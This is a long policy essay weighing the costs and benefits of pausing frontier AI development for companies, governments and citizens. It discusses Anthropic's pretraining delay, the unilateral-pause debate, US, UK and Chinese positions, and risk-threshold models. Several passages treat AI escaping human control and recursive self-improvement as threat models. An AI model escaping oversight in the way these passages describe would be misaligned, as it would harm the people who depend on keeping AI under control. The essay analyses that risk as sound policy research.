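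According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the whole industry does. Such a business plan is hard to reconcile with an essay in which Amodei says that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In the November essay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei says that "full" self-improvement, without human intervention or understanding, would be dangerous for any company to attempt. Anthropic can plan to use AI heavily in research and still oppose the full version, but it would have a strong commercial reason to keep moving closer to it.

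Mowshowitz also reports figures that bear on what a pause would cost Anthropic:

- It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could survive a short pause.
- Its commitments to buy computing power came to roughly $800 billion, which it would presumably still owe. It could use some of that capacity to serve customers or do safety research.
- Its revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion. Growth slowed to 45% over three months, which Mowshowitz puts down partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of rivals.

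The slower growth suggests that customers notice within months when a developer falls behind. But revenue still grew by almost half in the quarter, so they don't all leave at once.

Investors may have less power to prevent a pause at Anthropic than at other companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. A company run by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to stockholders. Anthropic's managers may therefore take into account some of the loss that would fall on other people. The filing's summary of the balancing duty does not specify how much weight they must give that loss, though in the running example a weight of one-tenth was enough to bring the firm's threshold close to society's.

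### What Anthropic does alone and what it makes conditional

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for rivals. It delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which the model first learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says in the passage StanislavKrym quotes that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment first. He calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one.

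Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model somewhat understates the effect. Research on better methods continues while pretraining waits, so most of the progress goes ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done in any case. If so, Anthropic gave up little, and the delay is weak evidence about its threshold. If Amodei is right that six weeks is a lot to give up, Anthropic made a large sacrifice to put off dangerous capabilities only briefly. The delay could still be useful if the company uses it to fix security weaknesses that would otherwise have let someone steal the model.

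Anthropic has acted alone on steps whose burden it could bear, but the larger steps depend on what others do. It calls on governments to require other frontier companies to match its first step, and it needs the rest of the industry for the second and China for a pause. Competition also puts pressure on written safety commitments. 三立新聞網's *美中AI競賽白熱化！Anthropic執行長喊話全球暫停開發 唯開出1前提* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that Anthropic had adjusted its safety floor because of competition.

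If two developers each promise to pause only when the other does, both could pause or both could carry on, and neither would break its promise. Each needs a reason to believe the other will pause. If developers can also relax their safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. Conditional commitments protect a careful developer from falling behind for no benefit, but they work only if someone can check what the others are doing and at least one company is willing to go first.

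### Whether one company should go first

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would like a global pause but opposes stopping alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. Under Plan C, which is for a world where the race continues, the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. They would spend that time on alignment research, then release their system at the last moment before the others caught up. SURA is his name for the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

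Alexander's main objection is that a careful company that drops out gives up the lead that Plan C would use and does little or nothing to make Plan A more likely. He also wants to save the lead for later because alignment researchers would learn most from models on the brink of superintelligence. Amodei's argument about 2023 follows the same logic, that a month of safety research is more useful when models are more advanced, so a developer that pauses too early uses up time it would have needed more later. Waiting is risky because nobody knows exactly where the brink is, and a company that misjudged it would lose the whole benefit of its lead.

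The researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander is attacking a weak version of the idea. In the plan Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, one frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if nobody else pauses. The company can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It can then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition.

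Irving also disputes the assumption that companies would find a conditional pause easier to accept than a unilateral one. A company that promises to pause if others do has to decide whether they have, based on ambiguous evidence and reasoning about what its rivals will do next. Irving says companies tend not to act on evidence of that kind. A company that stops unilaterally can act on its own decision. It also needs no agreement with its competitors, so it avoids some of the legal difficulties that Amodei expects with coordination.

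The running example shows how much Irving's version could change the calculation. Suppose the firm pauses as a trial. If nobody follows, it restarts after losing $20 billion, a tenth of what a full lone pause would cost it, and the danger stays the same. If everybody follows, the pause costs the firm $50 billion and removes 92% of the danger. A failed trial costs the world $15 billion, and a successful one $1 trillion. All these figures are invented except the 92%, which comes from *Agreements Have a Clock*.

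| Chance that rivals follow | Firm's threshold for the trial | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none (126%) | 2.7% |
| 3% | 43% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 6% | 1.1% |

A firm that stayed paused whatever its rivals did would usually lose the full $200 billion. If a lone pause removed none of the danger and rivals had a 10% chance of following, this would not be worthwhile for the firm at any probability of catastrophe. The firm can afford to try a pause because it can restart if rivals don't follow.

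Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the firm in the example shared his estimate, it should begin the trial pause if it thought the chance of rivals following was above about 15% (at the low estimate) or about 5% (at the high one). Amodei thinks China is very unlikely to join. But the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX have all said he is right about pacing, and a trial pause would be a good way to find out whether they meant it. I think this is the best argument for Irving's plan, although a pause by American companies alone could last only as long as their lead over China.

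Alexander could reply that a failed trial also uses up part of the lead. If a failed trial made the danger 5% worse, the trial would do more harm than good whenever the chance of rivals following was below about 5%. On Dearnaley's figures, a permanent lone stop doubles the danger, so the chance of rivals following would have to be above 52% to justify it. A short trial is therefore much easier to justify than a promise to stop for good.

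### Does the danger depend on who builds it?

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that a global pause may not happen and that people should prepare for the race to continue. But in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he denies that moderate calls to stop would damage those preparations. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could hurt Plan C but reasonable ones probably help it, though he isn't sure. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

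In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that Plan C amounts in practice to an openly nationalist race. In both cases, he argues, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to gain more room to act before the bad guys catch up. He instead prefers rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them, though he says he has only medium confidence in his conclusions.

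Dearnaley's figures show how this objection works in practice. Suppose five companies each believe that the risk is 20% if they win and 40% if anyone else does. Each concludes that its own pause would double the danger, so none pauses. At most one of the five can be right. The others are mistaken about the sign of e, and they have a financial reason to make this mistake. A developer that thinks itself unusually safe should therefore discount that belief, even though one company may be more careful than the rest.

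*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces the analogies Alexander used in his reply to Buterin. Alexander wants everyone to sign a nuclear disarmament treaty, but would not ask one country to give up its weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He hates war, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender. Pace answers with analogies in which the competitor's project is the threat. In one, a company that works on AI safety starts to build a doomsday device because a rival is building one, and justifies this by saying that its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

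The two men describe different kinds of danger. A country's nuclear weapons may deter an enemy from attacking with nuclear weapons, so giving them up alone can make war more likely. If every developer adds its own chance of losing control of an AI system, any developer that stops removes some of the danger, and e is positive. If all that matters is which company gets there first, a pause changes the winner, and e can be negative. AI probably poses both kinds of danger. An accident during training or internal use can happen at each company separately, while permanent dominance by one company or state depends on who is ahead. People who worry mainly about accidents therefore have more reason to want a company to stop alone than people who worry mainly about who wins.

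The sides also disagree about c. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that the cost of stopping too much is tiny compared with the cost of stopping too little. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, so the risk of never restarting is low. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), takes the opposite view. It argues that AI progress depends on better computer chips and rapidly increasing investment, and that investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end the investment boom, which would be difficult to restart. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

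If wolajacy is right, c for a global pause includes a long delay to AI's benefits and perhaps their permanent loss, so it could be many times the $1 trillion in the running example. A cost of $10 trillion would raise society's threshold from 1% to 10%. The argument is much weaker against a trial pause by one company, since its rivals would continue to raise money and buy chips. The company that paused would face the main financial risk, because its investors might leave before it was clear whether others would follow.

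## How governments weigh a pause against rivalry

A government that orders a pause can stop every AI developer on its territory at once, so customers have no domestic rival to switch to. This removes much of the business stealing that makes a single company reluctant to stop. The government also counts the benefits its citizens would lose, which no developer captures. It worries about growth and tax revenue too, but tax is part of the income the country would lose, so a careful total counts it only once. Against these costs, the government weighs a catastrophe that would kill its citizens and wreck its economy, whereas a company can lose no more than its own value.

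A state that paused AI development while a rival carried on could also lose military and political power, perhaps permanently. Companies face no close equivalent to this cost, which dominates the public argument about pausing and depends entirely on what the rival does.

### The state's threshold, alone and together

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pause costs a leading AI state $0.8 trillion in lost growth and delayed benefits, plus a strategic loss of $3 trillion if its rival carries on. The state would bear $25 trillion of the $100 trillion loss from a catastrophe. Pausing alone removes only half of the danger because the rival's projects account for the rest, so the state should pause alone only if the probability of catastrophe is above 3.8 / (0.5 × 25), or about 30%. If the rival also pauses, the state avoids the strategic loss and the two pauses remove all of the danger,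 so the threshold falls to 0.8 / 25, or about 3%.

| Pause | Cost to the party | Loss it would bear | Share of the danger removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State alone, with strategic loss | $3.8 trillion | $25 trillion | Half | 30% |
| State alone, without strategic loss | $0.8 trillion | $25 trillion | Half | 6% |
| State and rival together | $0.8 trillion | $25 trillion | All | 3% |
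| The whole world, all parties pausing | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | All | 1% |

At the 5% probability used earlier, the state should join a mutual pause but refuse to pause alone. The strategic loss accounts for 24 of the 30 percentage points of difference between the two.

On these figures, the state is no more cautious than the company. If a developer could remove half of the danger by pausing alone, its threshold would be 23%, lower than the state's 30%. For a joint pause, both thresholds are about 3%. Giving the decision to a government therefore does not by itself bring the threshold close to society's.

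Strategic loss is partly a transfer, like business stealing, because some of the power one state loses goes to another. If the whole $3 trillion were a transfer, the lone pause would cost the world only the remaining $0.8 trillion, and the world's threshold for it would be 1.6%. Amodei and others who fear authoritarian dominance would object that a Chinese lead would harm people far beyond the United States. But even if the whole $3 trillion were a real loss to the world, the world's threshold would be 7.6%, a quarter of the state's.

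The $3 trillion figure also depends on how long the pause lasts. A country that paused for less time than its lead over rivals would give up some of that lead but stay ahead, so its strategic loss could be much smaller.

### Most of the victims live elsewhere

A state, like a company, bears only part of the harm it causes. In the example, the state bears 80% of the cost of a worldwide pause but 25% of the loss, and the rest of the loss falls on people outside its borders. Its threshold is therefore 3.2 times society's.

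A quarter is roughly the American share of world output, so it is a fair estimate of the American share of the loss if the loss is mainly economic. It is far too high if the loss is mainly deaths, because only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. At $10 million per life, as before, a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost the United States $3,300 trillion. The American threshold for a joint pause would fall from 3.2% to 0.024%, compared with 0.00125% for the world. Counting lives makes the United States far more willing to pause, but widens the gap between its threshold and the world's from about 3-fold to 19-fold.

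Countries with few leading AI developers have good reason to press other governments to slow down, but almost no ability to reduce the danger by themselves. Suppose a joint pause would cost such a country $0.02 trillion and a catastrophe would cost it $3 trillion. The joint pause would be worthwhile for it if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.7%, a lower threshold than the world's. But if stopping its own developers reduced the danger by only 0.5%, no probability of catastrophe would justify pausing alone.

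### What American cost–benefit rules would pay

The United States government puts a price on reducing its citizens' risk of death, for instance when it decides how safe roads should be. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply those prices to global catastrophes, counting only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

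Shulman and Thornley's calculation starts from a set of measures that would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over ten years. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures would therefore cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives on average. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, is $7 million. At that price the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, the highest rate that American guidance uses, which leaves $646 billion.

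The package passes the cost-benefit test because it would cost less than $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the case does not rely on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

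Most of the package concerns pandemics, and at most $10 billion of it goes to AI safety research and governance. But the same prices apply to any policy that saves lives, including a pause. At the cautious price, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $6.46 trillion to the United States. A lone pause that cost $3.8 trillion would have to remove about 0.6 points to be worthwhile. Because it removes only half of the danger, the risk of catastrophe would have to be at least about 1.2%. For a joint pause that cost $0.8 trillion and removed the whole danger, the threshold is about 0.12%. The same official prices put the American loss from a global catastrophe that was certain to happen at $646 trillion even after discounting, compared with $25 trillion in the running example.

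The case for a pause still depends on how high the risk is. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century, or about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. A lone pause that halved that risk would be worth $3.4 trillion, slightly less than it cost. A joint pause would be worth $6.8 trillion and cost $0.8 trillion. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is far higher, and if the lower figure applied to the coming decade, the lone pause would be worth $32 trillion.

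These results hold only if the catastrophe kills billions of people, which many ways of losing control of AI might not do, and if the pause removes risk for the decade instead of postponing it. Those who put rivalry first could reply that $3 trillion is too little for a permanent loss of national independence. Raising the lone threshold to 10% at the cautious official prices would require a strategic loss of about $31.5 trillion, roughly a year of American output. They might accept that figure, but it is about ten times what the example assumes for falling behind in AI.

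Shulman and Thornley think some ways of slowing technology cost too much. They argue that voters would reject a policy that paid researchers to switch to other work because their field posed a very small risk. In another of their examples, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, which would gain $646 billion, but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. If several countries paused together, they would also share the cost, and none of them would lose strategic ground to the others.

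### What dependence on AI investment adds

In September 2026 Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, described the economic obstacle to a pause in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He cited a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so any commercial setback for the leading companies would probably affect the whole economy. With GDP a little over $30 trillion, that is about $0.8 trillion, the same as the hypothetical cost of the state's pause. Companies would still need chips to run their existing models, so a pause would not remove all of that spending, and part of it goes on imported equipment. But investment also supports wages and share prices, and AI stocks fell in the week after the companies' leaders merely endorsed slowing down.

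The blog Bayesian Investor roughly models how far share prices might fall. It assumes that an international agency enforces a two-year pause from the start of 2028, cutting spending on AI training by 90% and slowing progress to a fifth of its normal rate. In the central case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately drops by 27.8%, a loss of $20 trillion. After a year the loss is still 17.6%.

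| Part of the market | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Companies outside AI | 12% | 1% |

The length of the pause makes little difference in this model, where the immediate fall is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. On these figures, a government would gain little with investors by promising a short pause. Other assumptions matter more. The fall is 18.9% when AI is less central to growth and depends less on new training runs, and 35.9% when both are high. The investor who built the model calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary.

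It would be a mistake to put $20 trillion in the state's row, which would raise its threshold for a joint pause to 80%. Share prices reflect decades of expected profits, and foreigners own some of the shares. The model also assumes that markets in 2028 expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040 if nobody pauses. A country on that path would lose far more than $25 trillion in a catastrophe, so anyone who uses that growth to estimate the cost of pausing must also use it to estimate the loss.

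Governments may still give the fall in share prices more weight than its economic significance justifies. Savers and employees would notice it within days, whereas nobody could observe the catastrophe that a pause had prevented. The investor expects the economic damage to create moderate political pressure to weaken a pause, but expects fear of job losses to push voters the other way.

### The American position

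President Donald Trump's public statements about AI risk changed considerably between September and November 2026. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. If he is right, an American pause would have negative effectiveness (e), because it would increase the danger.

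The next day he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", in a post quoted in the Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. On this view p is close to zero, so no pause could be worth its cost. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that, before he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

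By November Trump accepted that AI posed risks but considered them manageable. He told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) notes that the interview came five days after his party lost the House and the Senate, so his position may reflect the change in Congress as much as a change in his estimate of the danger.

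Trump did not move steadily towards regulation after that. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in China that the risks needed careful management, but that Washington would resist measures that stifled development (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). On 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Beijing's short account of the meeting gave little more detail.

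Trump's estimate of p in the rule seems to have risen from almost nothing, while his view of the strategic loss stayed the same. Guardrails that preserve the American lead require the least sacrifice of any precaution available to a state that thinks this way. None of these statements supports a pause.

### The British and Chinese positions

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI systems capable of building themselves were bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists its four guardrails:

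- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four limits how fast AI may advance. But strictly enforcing the first would mean stopping any developer that could not meet it, and meeting it may be hard. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham's emphasis on an international deal is what one would expect from a country that would bear little of the cost of a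 pause and could do little about the danger alone.

Chinese officials also fear AI risks other than loss of control. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six major AI risks, the first of which was the threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen also named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. Human extinction was not on the list, as Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, and China rejected that month's American warnings as "fearmongering".

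Other parts of the Chinese state take loss of control more seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers who had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers raised. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an official safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. China has also had binding interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023. Trump's remark to CBS that China had no restrictions was therefore misleading, although those measures do not limit how fast AI may advance.

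The clearest statement came in mid-November, when an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

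### How well the rivalry argument holds up

In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears from people who work on AI. They argue that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does. Since China won't, they conclude, America can't. Thompson notes that many people who rely on the claim that China won't slow down begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

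The second step is roughly right in the running example for any probability of catastrophe between 3% and 30%. Above 30%, the state should pause even if its rival is certain to continue, and below 3% it should not pause even if its rival would too. Between those thresholds, the answer depends on how likely the rival is to follow, and "China won't" is the extreme case in which that likelihood is zero. The table assumes that the state stays paused whatever the rival does.

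| Chance that the rival follows | State's threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 75% | 7% |
| 100% | 3% |

A state that put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, Amodei's lower figure, should pause if the chance of China following were above 60%. At his higher figure of 25%, a chance of about 11% would be enough. So as the danger grows, the argument against pausing requires more confidence that China will carry on.

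The evidence on that prediction is mixed. The *Qiushi* essay and Xi's call for cooperation on safety, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggest that Beijing might consider some limits. The plans of Chinese developers suggest otherwise, as does Trump's claim in September that Xi also wanted to leave things alone. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match humans but don't yet expect it to far surpass them. If so, they would see less danger than Anthropic does and less reason to stop.

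A joint pause may cost a trailing rival less than it costs the leader. In the example, the rest of the world bears only $0.2 trillion of the $1 trillion cost. If the rival bore all of that $0.2 trillion, and $17 trillion of the loss from a catastrophe, its threshold would be 1.2%. A joint pause would also preserve the leader's advantage, which would suit a rival that expected to fall further behind but not one that hoped to overtake.

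The risk of losing control also weakens the rivalry argument, because a system that escaped its builders would not help them win. The state loses its strategic position only if the rival's project succeeds, so the $3 trillion loss should be multiplied by the probability that no catastrophe happens first. This lowers the threshold for pausing alone only slightly, from 30% to 27%, because the rival's project would still probably succeed at those levels of risk.

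The shared danger matters more for how it affects the rival's own decision. Beijing would have a selfish reason to stop if it believed that an uncontrolled system would destroy the party's hold on power whichever country built it. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study whether such a danger restrains the competitors or drives them on. But much of what Chen fears is the use of AI by hostile people and countries, and a Chinese pause would do little to protect China from that. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem.

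American policy can also change the chance that China follows. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that, days before the November summit, the United States moved to limit several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Such controls might lengthen the American lead, allowing a longer pause with less strategic disadvantage, but they might also make Beijing less willing to cooperate. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as a pretext to escalate the rivalry. In the example, if escalation cut the chance of the rival following from 50% to 10%, the state's threshold would rise from 12% to 25%.

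The research organisation RAND proposes that Washington prepare for several outcomes before committing itself. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, aims to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with control over its future. RAND wants the government to spend money now on safety research, on tracking the computing power behind AI at home and abroad, on ways to verify possible agreements and on emergency plans. Without a way to check whether China had stopped, an American president could not tell whether the 30% or the 3% threshold applied.

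## How citizens weigh the same choice

A citizen can do almost nothing alone to prevent a catastrophe, so a citizen's threshold is the probability of catastrophe at which to support a pause by governments or companies. Citizens also differ more from one another than companies or states do. A year's delay does little harm to a healthy person, but a sick person may miss the cure they were waiting for.

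### What the polls can show

In spring 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 American adults what the government should prioritize. Of these, 80% wanted it to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. In June, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought developers should either wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never build it. All three polls were taken before the developers themselves called for a slower pace in September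 2026.

Gallup's question includes slower development as a downside but doesn't specify how much slower. None of these questions includes the risk of falling behind China, which dominates the argument between governments. A respondent who would accept a one-year delay might refuse a ten-year one, or any delay that China didn't share.

A poll answer about AI, like a developer's announcement that a risk is acceptable, reflects both an estimate of the danger and a threshold for how much danger is acceptable. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% and has a threshold of 0.1%, while another puts it at 20% and has a threshold of 5%. Both will tell a pollster that AI development should slow down. A third person who puts the chance at 2% and has a threshold of 5% will say it should continue, even though their estimate is four times the first person's.

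A pollster could measure thresholds by telling each of four random groups of respondents a different chance of catastrophe (0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20%), and telling all of them that a pause would remove the risk but delay new medicines by a year. The share of each group that favoured a pause would show how thresholds vary across the population. Answers would be less reliable from people who did not believe the stated figure, and many people find it hard to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

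### The citizen's row

In the running example, whose figures are invented, a joint pause costs the leading state $0.8 trillion, or about $2,400 for each of its 330 million people. If the catastrophe were purely economic, the state's $25 trillion loss would come to about $75,000 each, and a citizen would have the same threshold as the state, 3.2%.

The calculation is different if the catastrophe kills people. Suppose a one-year pause delays medical progress, and this delay raises a healthy adult's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points and a sick old person's by 5 points. Someone who counts only survival compares this increase with their chance of dying in the catastrophe, so if the pause removes the whole danger, their threshold equals the increase. The table also includes lost income, with each life valued at $10 million.

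| Citizen | Cost of the pause | Loss from the catastrophe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only money | $2,400 | $75,000 | 3.2% |
| Healthy adult | $2,400 and a 0.1% chance of dying | $10 million | 0.12% |
| Sick old person awaiting a cure | $2,400 and a 5% chance of dying | $10 million | 5% |

At a 5% probability of catastrophe, the healthy adult should strongly favour the pause, while the sick person has no reason to prefer either course. How much each values their own life hardly matters, because it multiplies both the cost and the loss.

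A majority vote and a count of lives can favor different choices. Suppose 98% of the world's 8 billion people are like the healthy adult and 2% are like the sick one. The pause would then cause about 16 million extra deaths, so it would save lives on balance only if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.2%. At 0.15%, almost everyone would vote for the pause out of self-interest, although it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

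### Income against extinction

Medicine is only part of what a pause would delay. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks how much risk of extinction society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a fraction g every year and carries a constant annual risk δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it before switching it off for good. One more year of running it makes every later year richer by g, at the price of a chance δ of losing all those years. The gain and the loss balance when

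v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people who consume c. Jones takes it to be about six for Americans today.

The rule is a cost–loss ratio when written as δ = g / v(c). The cost is the growth people give up by stopping, and the loss is the value of the life they would have had. If AI raised consumption by 10% a year, the threshold would be 10/6, or about 1.7% a year. The AI Futures Project's example of a legal cap is far higher, at about 11% a year.

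As people get richer, v(c) rises, because extra income brings them less benefit while staying alive matters as much as ever. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra income falls. With γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same benefit, while with γ above 1, the benefit of more income approaches a ceiling. The table gives the best policy when AI adds 10% a year to consumption and the extinction risk is 1% a year.

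| γ | Years to run AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk were 2%, g/δ would be 5, which is below the current value of life, so society should never switch the system on for any of these values of γ. The value of γ matters even more when income gains can be unlimited. With γ = 1, a large enough gain in income can justify any risk short of certain extinction. If the alternative is today's standard of living, even infinite income would justify a one-time risk of at most 14% with γ = 2 and 8% with γ = 3.

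By the same reasoning, rich citizens would tolerate less risk than poor ones. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and would tolerate a 4% annual risk for 10% growth. A person who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would tolerate about 0.8%. This assumes that AI raises everyone's income at the same rate, which is doubtful.

Extra income is worth less to people as they get richer, but health benefits do not lose value in the same way, because lives saved by AI are measured in the same units as lives lost to it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality.

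### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He counts only people who are now alive and leaves future generations aside. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 more years each on average. If it goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

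(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. A pause offers a choice between now and later, and Bostrom's second model fits it better. Each year of waiting exposes people to ordinary death, at 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average, while safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining danger. His formula implies that waiting is worthwhile when the initial risk is greater than

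(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the much lower rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to this same level.

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to a threshold of 19%. That means waiting a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If safety work halves the risk each year, the threshold is 3.4%, and the wait from 50% shortens to just under four years. If it removes only 1% a year, people should launch at once even at 50%, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow.

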